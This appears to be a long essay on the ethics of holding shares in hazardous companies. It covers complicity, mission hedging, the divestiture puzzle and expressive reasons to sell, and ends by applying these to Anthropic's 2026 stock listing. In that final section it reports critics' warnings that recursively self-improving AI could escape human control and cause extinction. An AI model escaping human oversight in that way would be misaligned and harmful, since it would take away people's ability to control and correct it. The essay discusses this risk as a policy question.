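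Donating the profits could make one kind of taint worse. On Cannon's account, absorbing excuses for their group damages people, and "the money goes to a good cause" is an unusually good excuse because it is true. Mildenberger treats investing and then donating as two separate acts, and thinks only the donation promises ethical worth. He also worries that people who have done something good allow themselves a little immorality afterwards. A donor who adopts this policy should therefore decide in advance what would make her sell, rather than treat each year's grants as enough reason to keep the investment.

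Good results can still outweigh complicity, and it matters who benefits. Suppose the donor spends the $400,000 protecting the people who live beside the depot, and they would rather she kept the shares. Her position is then like Jim's, because the people her scruples are meant to protect want her to set those scruples aside. If she gives the money to an opera house in another city, the benefit goes to people other than the residents who bear the danger.

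### Holding more of a company because you oppose it

Investing in a hazardous venture and giving away the gains does more good than refusing only if the shares earn more than other investments would, or if the returns come when money can do more good. Roth Tran shows that timing alone can give a foundation reason to hold extra shares in a company it opposes, even if they earn no more than other investments. She calls this "mission hedging".

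In her model, a foundation wants to reduce a harmful activity, such as smoking. It chooses its investments, and then something happens that changes both the amount of smoking and the value of its shares. The foundation spends whatever money it then has on reducing smoking, and cares only about how much smoking is left at the end.

A dollar spent on fighting smoking may do more good when more people smoke. If an advertising campaign persuades a certain fraction of smokers to quit, it helps more people when there are more smokers. If tobacco shares also do well when people smoke more, an anti-smoking foundation that owns them will have extra money when each dollar does the most good. For other missions, a dollar may do more good as the problem worsens because each further loss does more harm. Losing the last patch of a species' habitat, for example, does far more harm than losing the first.

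For each dollar of the endowment, a small shift from asset *k* to asset *j* changes the expected benefit in proportion to

Cov(*U*, *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ) + E(*U*) × E(*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ)

*U* is the good that one more dollar would do, *r* is an asset's return, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The first term is the gain from good timing, and the second is the usual comparison of average returns. With equal average returns, the foundation should buy more of the objectionable company if its shares tend to outperform the alternative when money is most useful.

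The table gives a made-up example in which smoking is equally likely to rise or fall.

| | Smoking rises | Smoking falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million in tobacco shares becomes | $1.3 million | $0.9 million | $1.1 million |
| $1 million in other shares becomes | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| People who quit per $1,000 spent | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| People who quit, with tobacco shares | 5,200 | 1,800 | 3,500 |
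| People who quit, with other shares | 4,400 | 2,200 | 3,300 |

Both investments raise the same amount on average, but the tobacco shares help 200 more people quit. The shares would still be the better choice if their average return were up to 6.7 percentage points lower.

An anti-smoking foundation that uses mission hedging makes money from cigarettes on purpose, which seems to offend against integrity more than any other policy. But the hedge doesn't have to give the foundation an interest in more smoking. If the bad outcome means 50,000 more smokers, the tobacco shares pay for only 800 more people to quit than other shares would, so the foundation still has good reason to hope that smoking falls. Its shares are closer to insurance than to the surgeon's tobacco shares, which gave her a personal stake in the failure of her life's work. A foundation would still have a reason to refuse if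 it were committed to having nothing to do with the tobacco trade, or if its staff might slacken. Roth Tran notes that people may fight a company less hard if its shares help to pay their salaries.

Roth Tran also mentions ways to hedge without owning the company, such as buying options, contracts that pay out if its share price rises. Someone who holds only an option isn't an owner, which addresses the main argument for complicity, and using the proceeds to fight smoking addresses the objection to profiting. A foundation could also own a company that makes tobacco-related medical devices, though this would probably be a weaker hedge. Some donors might object to any of these investments, but 64% of American private foundations received no donations in 2011.

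### When the disaster takes the money too

Mission hedging works only if money is useful when the shares pay most, and it isn't enough that the harm is worst then. Suppose that in the example the government banned anti-smoking campaigns whenever smoking rose, so that money spent in those years achieved nothing. Money from the tobacco shares would then help an average of 900 people to quit, compared with 1,100 for the other shares. The hedge would fail even though the tobacco shares still paid most when smoking was worst.

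A catastrophe can also ruin the company, so that its shares are worth least just when the victims need help. It may destroy the rest of the portfolio too, or leave nobody to help and no time to spend the money. Tobacco shares are a promising hedge because cigarettes do their harm steadily while the companies stay profitable. An explosives company makes its profits in the years without an accident, and a serious accident could bankrupt it. Its shares could still be useful if the business grew for several years first, but only if a foundation sold some of them and spent the money on prevention before the accident happened.

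Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers a related hedge, in which people buy AI shares because they fear that a sudden advance in AI will take away their income. AI agents wrote most of the paper to Chen's specification, and Chen warns that one of its later propositions is wrong as stated. In the model, the more likely the advance is to cause human extinction, the smaller the premium investors will pay for AI shares, because a payout is worthless if nobody is alive to spend it. The model also suggests that a good hedge may be expensive. If other investors already want AI shares as insurance, they will have bid up the price, and a foundation that buys at that price should expect a lower return.

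### The buyer on the other side

An investor who rejects both policies and decides to sell faces Cahn's puzzle: if owning the shares is wrong, selling them helps the buyer do the same wrong. Cahn published it in 1987, during the campaign over South Africa, and aimed it at people who think that owning certain shares is wrong in itself. Daniel Cohen replied that selling was only a way to put pressure on the South African government. Gordon and Sadowsky answered that this doesn't resolve the puzzle, because someone who sells only to create pressure needn't believe that owning the shares is wrong.

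Walters (1988), in *Morally Acceptable Divestiture*, argued against the premise that it is wrong to entangle other people in immorality. He compared an investor who sells to a worker in an immoral job who has promised to stay until there is a replacement. If the premise were true, he argued, that worker could never resign on principle. Gordon and Sadowsky replied that a promise counts for less the worse the job is, and that a worker who has made no such promise can simply leave. When the worker leaves, the employer makes a separate decision to hire someone else, whereas a seller directly makes the buyer an owner.

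Walters also suggested that selling may be the best a person can do in a bad situation, even if it isn't morally perfect. Gordon and Sadowsky thought this avoided the puzzle, since someone who believes that owning the shares and entangling someone else are both wrong still does wrong by selling. But Cahn's premises don't make the two wrongs equal. Someone who keeps the shares may remain an owner for decades, while someone who sells them helps a willing buyer once. Walters's answer doesn't refute Cahn, but it is enough for a trustee who has to choose.

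Gordon and Sadowsky point out that an owner might renounce the shares instead of selling them. Futility Closet's *The Divestiture Puzzle* (2011) summarises Cahn's objection that renouncing shares spreads their value among the other shareholders and makes those shareholders more culpable. The effect would be tiny. If the pension fund's 0.3% disappeared, someone with 1% of the company would own 1.003%, without having done anything to acquire the difference. A better objection is that the trustees would have given up $150 million of their members' money to avoid selling to an insurer that wanted the shares.

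*Dr. David G. Dick Presents Research Paper* (Haskayne School of Business, 2019) describes a paper in which David Dick and Brent Odland propose two other solutions to the puzzle. The company could stop the practices that taint its shares, or it could close, which would destroy the shares. An owner of 0.3% can't bring about either alone.

More recently, Cahn compared selling the shares to getting rid of a dangerous toy by selling it to another family. But selling the toy endangers children who were safe before, whereas selling shares in the explosives company doesn't change the danger to the town. The comparison would be fairer if the seller knew about a danger that the buyer could not discover, because the buyer would then unknowingly take on a responsibility. Before selling, a fund that learns of such a danger in private meetings should press the company to disclose it.

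The puzzle also arises only if owning the shares is wrong for everyone. Integrity doesn't imply that it is, since a cancer charity can sell its tobacco shares to a pension fund without thinking the fund is betraying anything. The risk of absorbing a company's excuses varies by owner. Complicity is the difficult case, because a buyer who understands the danger and has no plan to reduce it will be as complicit as the seller was, though that is the buyer's own choice.

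Someone who never buys the shares avoids the puzzle, because turning down an investment doesn't make anyone else an owner. This is an advantage of Cahn's advice that universities own no individual shares, since any company may become controversial after they invest in it. Whether an investor already owns the shares also matters when the profits will be given away. If the children's charity kept its explosives shares for a while and spent the dividends on protecting the town, it would be making the best of a connection it didn't choose. A donor who buys the same shares to fund the same work chooses to become an owner, so she needs better evidence than the charity does that the extra returns are real.

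## What an investment, or a refusal to invest, expresses

A young man who burned his draft card at a rally during the Vietnam War can hardly have shortened the war, but everyone there could tell that he was outraged by the draft. If he had burned the same card at home to light a fire, nobody could have taken it as a protest. People who defend divestment often reason as if selling shares were like burning the card at the rally. They accept that the company will carry on as before, but think an investor should sell anyway because of what selling, or keeping the shares, would express. A reason based on what an act communicates or stands for is called an expressive reason.

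### How an act can carry meaning

The draft card example comes from Anderson and Pildes's *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000). On their account, people express a state of mind when they show it in speech or action, in a form that others could recognise. They needn't have that state of mind themselves, since a musician can play sad music without being sad. They also needn't be trying to communicate. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, though she hopes nobody will notice them.

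What people express depends largely on their reasons. Someone who stays away from her mother's hospital bed to avoid infecting her shows concern. If she stays away to spare herself unpleasantness, the same act is callous, even though that would be a good reason not to watch television. Anderson and Pildes conclude that expressive norms govern which considerations people may act on. They compare these norms to rules of grammar, which constrain how people speak without requiring them to produce as many grammatical sentences as possible. Similarly, an investor with the right attitude towards people living near a dangerous plant treats the danger to them as a reason when she decides what to own, but she isn't trying to express as much concern as she can.

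People don't fully control what they express. Teenagers who blare a car horn late at night may only want to call a friend, but they show a lack of consideration because they didn't think about the neighbours' peace. In *When Artists Fall*, Archer and Matheson distinguish the meaning a person intends, the attitude her act reveals, and the public meaning, which is what others can justifiably read into the act in context. All three can differ. An investor who sells tobacco shares might intend to condemn the industry, reveal that she cares mostly about her reputation, and give others good reason to think she expects cigarette sales to fall.

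A pension fund can express an attitude, even though it has no feelings, if its members are, as Anderson and Pildes put it, jointly committed to expressing that attitude as a body. They imagine a neighbourhood association whose members all dislike one resident but have agreed not to let personal dislikes affect its decisions. The association is friendly to him and invites him to its parties. A board of trustees can likewise oppose a company that most of the trustees privately admire. The shareholders of a listed company have made no such commitment to one another, so a shareholder doesn't automatically share in the attitudes the company expresses.

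### Why expression might matter when nothing changes

In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (first published in 1979), Hill (1991) considers protests that have no reasonable hope of success. The wrongdoers will not listen, the protester may be taking a risk, and the long-term effects may be slight or do as much harm as good. Some people admire the protester anyway, while others suspect that she just wants to look morally "pure". Hill defends such protests as a way for people to dissociate themselves from evil. This defence fits someone who already owns shares better than someone deciding whether to buy them, because the prospective buyer has no connection to the company to disown.

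Dissociation is also different from ending complicity. The pension fund could sell its 0.3% stake without disowning the company's conduct, for example by saying publicly that it needed the cash. It could also keep the shares and disown the conduct by openly dissenting.

The philosopher Robert Adams argued in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999) that it is good in itself to be for what is good and against what is evil, and that people can do this symbolically when they can do nothing else. A martyr who refuses to renounce her faith may achieve nothing by it, but she has stood up for what she loves. This explains why a futile gesture can be worth making. It also suggests that an investor who could do something practical, such as the health charity whose votes would decide whether a dangerous plant moved, has much less reason to settle for a symbolic gesture.

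The philosopher Robert Nozick, in his 1991 lectures *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, explained how one act can come to stand for many. A single snack does a dieter almost no harm, so on each occasion she is tempted to eat it. If she adopts the principle of never eating between meals, this snack comes to stand for all the others, and the harm of all of them counts against it. Eating it doesn't force her to eat the rest, but it weakens the principle and gives her reason to expect further lapses. In his later book *The Nature of Rationality*, Nozick proposed that people should choose the act with the highest decision-value, a weighted sum of three kinds of utility:

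decision-value = (*a* × causal utility) + (*b* × evidential utility) + (*c* × symbolic utility)

Causal utility is the value of what an act brings about, evidential utility is the value of what the act gives reason to expect, and symbolic utility is the value of what the act stands for. Their weights are *a*, *b* and *c*, respectively.

Refusing to invest looks like refusing a snack on a diet, because each purchase, like each snack, seems harmless on its own. Suppose a foundation has a rule against investing in 40 hazardous companies and would give up $10,000 a year to stay out of each. One of them would earn it an extra $50,000 a year. That investment looks worthwhile on its own, but if it stands for abandoning the whole rule, $400,000 a year counts against it. However, eating all the snacks would ruin the dieter's health, whereas investing in all 40 companies might have almost no effect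 on them. The foundation must already have some reason to value staying out of each company at $10,000 a year, such as avoiding complicity or serving its own mission. Adopting a rule can magnify that reason but can't supply it. The formula can't supply it either, since with a large enough *c* it could justify almost any gesture.

### What a refusal needs in order to express something

Investors sell shares every day because they need money or expect bad results, so a sale alone doesn't express a moral judgment about the company. Campaigns can give it that meaning. Once the boycotts over South Africa were under way, a church that sold shares in a company with business there could expect people to recognise the sale as a protest, much as people understood burning a draft card as a protest when it happened at a rally. Without such a convention, the seller has to explain why she sold.

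She must also know what she is turning down, and turn it down because of the danger. A charity that has always kept its money in government bonds hasn't refused shares in the explosives company if nobody at the charity ever considered buying them. Trustees who sell because they think the shares are overpriced haven't refused them in the relevant sense either, because the danger played no part in their decision.

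An act can express an attitude without any sacrifice, as a shrug expresses indifference. But someone who gives up only what she never wanted has hardly refused anything, and a sacrifice helps to show that the danger mattered to her. Several universities advertise that they have sold their "direct" holdings in fossil fuels. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff call most of these claims disingenuous, because universities now invest mainly through outside managers and pooled funds and have few direct holdings of any kind. Even Harvard, long known for managing its own money, held only about 3% of its endowment directly in 2024 ($1.6 billion of $53.2 billion). A university that makes this announcement while its pooled funds still own oil companies mostly shows that it wants to appear opposed to them.

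Refusals usually need publicity too, but a silent one can still express disapproval. Suppose the pension fund's trustees decide that the company is too dangerous to own, record this in their minutes and sell without telling anyone. On Anderson and Pildes's account, they have expressed disapproval, because anyone who read the minutes would recognise it. But a silent sale achieves little of what Hill valued, because people who knew that the fund owned the shares, and thought the trustees were comfortable with the company, have no reason to change their minds.

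Silence can also be wrong in itself. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024) gives the example of a company where many people knew about negligence and said nothing, and holds that such silence can amount to complicity. Trustees who learn of a danger unknown to the public should therefore not simply sell and keep quiet. A silent refusal is easier to defend when the danger is already well known, or when a public condemnation would wreck other shareholders' talks with the company.

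### Expression and signalling

A signal is an act meant to inform or influence others, and its value lies in its effect on them. To tell whether a reason to sell is expressive or about signalling, trustees can imagine that nobody will ever find out about the sale, or that everyone who might hear of it has already made up their minds. If the reason still applies, it doesn't depend on signalling.

The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith has argued that consumers can have a duty to signal. One shopper who pays more for ethically produced goods hardly affects how companies make them, but she can show other people that she is willing to do her part in a common effort. Paying extra makes her more believable, because anyone can claim to care. The argument works well for shoppers, because their friends see what they wear and eat, but badly for most private investors, because nobody sees their brokerage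 accounts. It could apply to a large fund that publishes its decisions.

Nagell (2011), in *Investor responsibility and Norway's Government Pension Fund*, contrasts two ways to defend the exclusion of companies from Norway's oil fund. On the clean-hands defence, an investor should sell the shares of any company whose conduct is unacceptable, whatever the results. Nagell thinks this gives too little weight to consequences. She prefers Appiah's argument that investors have reason to sell when doing so is likely to help people recognise a wrong. On this view, an investor should consider what each decision will signal, and investors with more influence may have a duty to use it.

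The fund's official aim is to avoid complicity, but much of its practice makes more sense as signalling. It publishes its exclusions, and it can readmit a company that reforms, as it did with the South African mining company DRD Gold. When it sold its shares in the Malaysian logging company Samling, the campaign group Global Witness urged other pension funds and banks to follow. By 2011 it also had a public observation list, containing only Siemens, so that it could show disapproval while keeping the shares. Independent evaluators saw a tension between selling shares to avoid involvement in wrongdoing and publishing the reasons, seemingly to influence companies and other investors. The tension is milder than it sounds, because publishing the reasons also lets a fund openly disown a company's conduct, and the fund's owners, the Norwegian people, may want an explanation.

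Nagell's case for signalling is persuasive for a fund as large as Norway's, but it rests on difference-making reasons. On this argument, an investor too small for anyone to notice has no reason to sell, and an owner whose threats would work better than a sale should keep the shares. People who call divestment "symbolic" often mean that it will change public opinion, and that claim needs evidence.

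### Whether shareholders endorse what they own

Nagell adds that if selling can shame a company, staying invested presumably helps to legitimise it, so doing nothing isn't neutral. Some campaigners go further and treat owning shares as endorsing the company. Liberman (2019), in *But I Voted for Him for Other Reasons!*, defines endorsement as supporting or standing with something in a way that affirms that one values it. An endorsement can be private, but it requires a favourable attitude and a choice to engage with the thing.

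By this standard, most shareholders don't endorse the companies they own. Fidelity's total market index fund, which Schanzenbach and Sitkoff mention, owns shares in 3,818 companies, and many of these are trying to put one another out of business, so nobody who buys the fund can be supporting them all. Even someone who picks a single company's shares usually shows only that she expects to make money. There are exceptions, such as a venture capitalist who joins a start-up's board and tells reporters that its founders will change the world.

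More plausibly, shareholders can condone what a company does, meaning they express a willingness to tolerate it. Archer and Matheson make a similar argument about honouring artists who have committed serious crimes, such as the film director Roman Polanski. The honour is for his films, and he may deserve admiration for them. But he also deserves indignation, and by honouring him the judges convey that admiration should come first.

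A shareholder doesn't honour anyone, but if she has studied a hazardous company and keeps its shares without comment, she appears to treat the return as a reason to own them and the danger as no reason against. Like the teenagers with the car horn, she may show a lack of concern without intending to. She can avoid this by voting for better safety or by saying publicly why she is keeping the shares. A saver who has never heard of the company doesn't condone anything, unless she has avoided finding out. Archer and Matheson also argue that authorities have more influence over what a culture tolerates, so it matters more if a teaching hospital keeps tobacco shares than if one of its dentists does.

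### Supporting a company for its good side

Investors who do endorse a company often say that they support its good work and deplore the rest. Liberman's doctrine of double endorsement sets out when this is acceptable. She modelled it on the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits people to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when aiming at that harm would be wrong. Her doctrine covers "mere" endorsements, which have no serious consequences, such as watching a disgraced producer's film on a streaming service that pays the same fee however many people watch. Buying a few existing shares is about as close to a mere endorsement as an investment can get.

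Suppose a foundation buys shares in a chemicals company and publicly praises it for making a cheap malaria drug. A gas leak at the company's plant could kill people in the nearby town. The foundation must be supporting the company because of the drug, and it must actually oppose the danger, since Liberman doesn't excuse people who are neutral about the bad side of what they endorse. It must also do its best to prevent misunderstanding. Three further conditions apply:

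1. The good and bad features must be separable in their shared social meaning. People can admire a statue of George Washington because he gave up power peacefully, while condemning him for owning slaves. They can't do the same with a Confederate monument by saying that it stands for states' rights, because the Southern states wanted those rights in order to keep slavery.
2. The bad features must not be overwhelmingly bad, and the good ones must significantly outweigh them.
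3. There must be no reasonable way to get the same good without the bad.

The foundation probably meets the separability condition, because few people who hear about the drug will think of the gas. This would be true even if nobody could make the drug without the gas, in which case the danger would be essential to the business in Budolfson's sense. Both tests are useful, because public meaning matters for what the foundation endorses, while complicity depends on what the company does. The foundation therefore can't use the drug's good name to defend itself against a charge of complicity.

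Proportionality is harder to judge, since it requires weighing the lives the drug saves against a risk to other people, who may get none of the benefit. Liberman admits that reasonable people will disagree in such cases. Most investors will fail the last condition. Buying existing shares doesn't produce any more of the drug, and the foundation could praise the drug, or pay for patients to receive it, without owning any of the company. The shares offer only a return, which is also available from thousands of other companies.

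Savers who rely on cheap index funds have a better excuse, though not always a strong one. The Fidelity fund charges 0.015% a year, while the same firm's "sustainability" fund charges 0.11%. On $100,000, that is $110 a year instead of $15, which most people with such savings could afford. But the sustainability fund is less diversified, with only 268 companies, and a ready-made fund may not exclude the company a saver objects to.

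### Whether words would do better

A trustee who wants to condemn a company can write to a newspaper. This costs nothing and lets her explain exactly what is wrong, whereas people can easily misread a sale of its shares. Symbolic campaigns can also crowd out more useful work. One critic, in statements collected by the National Association of Scholars, an American advocacy group, argued that fossil fuel divestment diverts students and staff from work that would make a real difference and could worsen the political divide that has blocked climate policy. During apartheid, Harvard's president, Derek Bok, rejected a broad sale of South African investments, and the university offered scholarships to Black South Africans instead.

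The scholarships clearly helped people, which a sale might not have done. But a university can usually speak out, pay for scholarships and sell its shares as well. Anderson and Pildes's account also implies that declaring an attitude isn't enough to have it. A father who never treats his daughter's interests as a reason to help her doesn't love her, even if he tells her he does. Similarly, trustees who declare that no decent investor would own a company, but keep their shares with no plan for using them, show that they don't take their declaration seriously. If they keep the shares to vote for better safety, their conduct fits their words and a sale would add little. So investors who disapprove of a company don't always have to sell, but those who have condemned it and have no use for their votes do have an expressive reason to.

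### If nobody is listening

Consequentialists can argue that expression is valuable only for its effects on an audience. A public sale may comfort victims, embarrass executives or encourage other investors. Without these effects, they can say, the seller gains only a pleasant feeling. The two sides of the fossil fuel debate have often failed to address each other's arguments on this point. *Fossil fuel divestment* (Healy and Debski, 2016) analysed press releases and news reports about American universities' decisions. Alignment with a culture of sustainability and social justice played a key part in decisions to sell. Universities that refused mainly cited the minimal or unknown impact of selling, the risk to the endowment, and fiduciary duty (the legal duty to act loyally and prudently for others).

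Anderson and Pildes can reply that expressive norms govern people's reasons, and people can act for callous reasons even when nobody is watching. Someone who stays away from her dying mother to avoid unpleasantness is callous even if her mother is unconscious and nobody else finds out.

But this reply doesn't show that an investor should sell. Anderson and Pildes also hold that people express respect and concern largely by trying to bring about what is good for others. If the residents near the explosives depot will be in the same danger whoever owns the shares, a trustee who has thought hard about them and keeps the shares need not be callous. Keeping the shares shows disrespect only if there is a convention that decent people sell. Similarly, attending a funeral does nothing for the dead, and staying away is disrespectful only because attending is the accepted way to show respect. A convention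 needs a community to sustain it, but once it exists, an act can have meaning without an audience, just as words do in a diary that nobody reads.

Something like this convention exists for cancer charities holding tobacco shares, and existed for churches holding shares in companies that operated in South Africa under apartheid. Most hazardous businesses have no such convention yet, so their investors have only a weak expressive reason to sell, though they may have a signalling reason to help establish one.

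### Whether institutions should stay neutral

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff call ethical divestment "speaking with the endowment". Their case against it draws on the Kalven Report, whose recommendations the University of Chicago adopted in 1967. According to the report, a university is "the home and sponsor of critics; it is not itself the critic", and it endangers its own work if it acts collectively on the issues of the day.

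They also argue that universities that take positions can't be consistent. Some adopted carefully worded policies on genocide and apartheid, hoping to limit divestment to rare and abhorrent cases, and then faced bitter arguments about whether the words applied to Israel. Princeton says it has cut ties with more than 90 companies, and its guidelines require a campus consensus before it does so. When students asked it to sell investments connected with Israel, the committee responsible declined to rely on polls or petitions to decide whether a consensus existed.

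One could reply, with Nagell, that an institution that keeps its shares isn't neutral either. But a university can largely keep its holdings neutral by announcing in advance that it invests only for risk and return. If everyone knows about the rule, nobody can justifiably read approval into any one holding. Nozick's account of principles supports this, since each holding then stands for the general policy instead of a view of the company. The rule works only if it has no exceptions, because once a university has sold its tobacco shares on moral grounds, people can reasonably ask what it thinks of everything it has kept.

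However, a university that allows no exceptions to neutrality also expresses a view, namely that nothing a company does to people could ever be a reason not to own it. This is acceptable for questions on which informed people disagree, but it would be shocking if the company used slaves. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff accept that the law may let charities avoid activities that governments have condemned as abhorrent, though they think even this is hard to reconcile with a university's openness to offensive ideas. The case for neutrality is much stronger when a hazardous venture's danger is still in dispute, because the university can do more good by studying the danger than by taking a position on it.

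Pension fund trustees face a similar difficulty, because the members may disagree about a company and usually haven't asked the board to speak for them. The trustees can take a position on behalf of the fund as a body, but they can't commit the members to believing it. If they sell on expressive grounds, they should make clear that the judgment is the board's own.

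## Do these reasons apply to frontier AI companies?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that it and a few existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26 billion for shares in a private sale at the same price. The public sale came to $81.3 billion before the banks running it used their option to buy extra shares. That was already a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

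Anthropic's prospectus warned potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Investors therefore can't easily claim they didn't know about the danger. But people who have studied frontier AI for years still disagree about whether Anthropic wrongs anyone by building it, which makes the listing a harder test case than tobacco.

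### What the critics wanted and what Anthropic replied

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay a few days later urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said that an OpenAI listing now would be "ill-advised", while Anthropic continued with its own listing.

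Some institutional investors asked Anthropic to delay its IPO. Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) describes a letter to Amodei about safety and security from Mark Levine, the city's comptroller. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* adds that Levine wanted the company to resolve concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development before listing. *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO* reported a similar request, also over safety concerns, from SOC, an American organisation that works with union pension funds. SOC made the same request to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the banks leading the sale, and on 10 November it published a letter urging caution. An investor who asks a company to postpone its listing may be happy to buy shares once the company has dealt with the concerns,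 so the request doesn't necessarily imply that nobody should own it.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* followed on 18 November. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of courting investors with "safety branding" while weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The nonprofit's complaints include Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development.

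The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and presumably doesn't think that building powerful AI is wrong. The signatures are therefore better evidence of shared distrust of Anthropic than of agreement that frontier AI imposes an unjustified risk. An investor could distrust Anthropic without thinking that frontier AI imposes such a risk, or the reverse.

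On the day of the listing, about a hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices, according to Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement and that Coxon spoke to them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company was trying to create a "race to the top", in which it shows that a careful developer can succeed commercially and other companies then compete on safety. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company also said that the industry should adopt a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models. After a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow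 down only if the whole industry does.

### Buyers who hand over capital

Unlike the insurer that bought the pension fund's 0.3% stake, a fund that bought shares in Anthropic's offering supplied the company with money. About 98% of the proceeds went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold, so a fund that spent $150 million gave the company roughly $147 million. A single buyer therefore had a difference-making reason to refuse, but still a weak one, because other investors would gladly have taken its place. The shares opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

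If everyone had refused to invest, Anthropic would have gone without $91.6 billion from the public and $26 billion from the technology companies. It would still have had substantial funds. By Mowshowitz's account, it had $131 billion on hand because it had spent so little of its earlier funding, and it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But it had also committed to about $800 billion of computing power, and the public offering covers only about 11% of that. A general boycott might have forced it to scale back some later plans. A partial boycott that lowered the offer price by 1% would have cost it $916 million, or about 0.1% of its computing bill.

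It is also unclear whether a successful boycott of a frontier AI company would do good or harm. Hardly anyone thinks the world would be healthier if a particular cigarette company had more money, but many people who fear AI think the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than with only its rivals there. If they are right, a successful boycott of Anthropic would do harm, because customers and researchers would go to less careful companies.

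Private rounds give individual investors more influence. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. GIC (2026), one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, helped lead the round, and MGX of Abu Dhabi and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, also took part. But the announcement named two dozen investors, and a company with that many backers can replace any of them. The people who funded Anthropic in 2021, before it had a product, were much harder to replace, so their investment is the clearest case of enabling.

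Anyone who bought the shares on the exchange from 19 November paid another investor, not the company, so complicity has to rest on ownership. Langtry's account of directors acting for each shareholder fits Anthropic less well than most companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had served as the company's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trust has the power to elect most of the board. According to Mowshowitz, the founders will in practice run the company indefinitely through a special share, and they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Investors keep some power because a supermajority of them can end the trust, according to Fortune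 (2026).

An ordinary shareholder therefore contributes less to the directors' authority at Anthropic than she would at other companies. This weakens both the charge that the company acts for her and her best excuse for keeping her shares. If the founders can outvote everyone else, she can't say she kept her shares to vote for better safety, unless she has some other way to influence the founders.

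People who own shares in Alphabet or Microsoft own a stake in frontier AI along with many other businesses. They also indirectly own a little of Anthropic, because both companies put money into the private sale. AI development is part of Alphabet's settled policy, so on Langtry's view Alphabet does it on its shareholders' behalf. But Alphabet could give up frontier models and still be an enormous advertising business, whereas Anthropic would have almost nothing left to sell. Budolfson's test is how essential the harm is, so by that test the reason to avoid Anthropic is stronger for each dollar invested. Many savers will own all of these companies anyway through index funds.

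The same test can be applied to Anthropic itself. In City AM's report, one of the people warning about AI called the risk from current models low and said the danger lay in recursive self-improvement. Anthropic could perhaps sell models like today's for years without pursuing that. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of the business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If so, the danger is essential to the business that investors paid for in November, even though it isn't essential to selling AI.

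### Whether building frontier AI is wrong

An investor can be complicit or tainted only if somebody is doing wrong. A tobacco company's products kill customers every year, whereas the worst harms people fear from frontier AI may never happen. So the wrong, if there is one, must be in imposing the risk of those harms.

Much of the evidence that the risk is serious comes from the people who build the technology. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%. He said that the company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as Randall reported. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers cited by Fortune (2026), the typical respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly severe, or 10% when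 the question was about humans losing control of AI. These are guesses about something with no precedent, and the survey is old for such a fast-moving field. Still, we would not let a company store explosives beside a town if its own safety staff put the chance of an explosion anywhere near 5%.

Direct Message News argues from consent. Securities law obliged Anthropic to warn the buyers of its shares, but "Nobody asked everyone else." Shareholders take on the risk in return for a possible profit. Someone who owns no shares, and may never have used a chatbot, bears the same risk of death with no chance of profit, and can't move away from it as a resident could move away from the depot.

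Lack of consent can't make an activity wrong on its own, because driving is acceptable even though pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk. It is acceptable because each trip is very unlikely to kill anyone, almost everyone gains from a world with roads, drivers follow public rules, and insurers compensate the injured. Frontier AI could also benefit almost everyone, since a medical breakthrough would help people who own no shares, and someone with an incurable illness might want the companies to hurry. But if Hubinger is even roughly right, frontier AI doesn't share driving's low risk of killing people, and no insurer could compensate anyone for extinction. As for public rules, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune. Anthropic's own call for a lawful way to pace releases suggests that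 it finds the present rules insufficient too.

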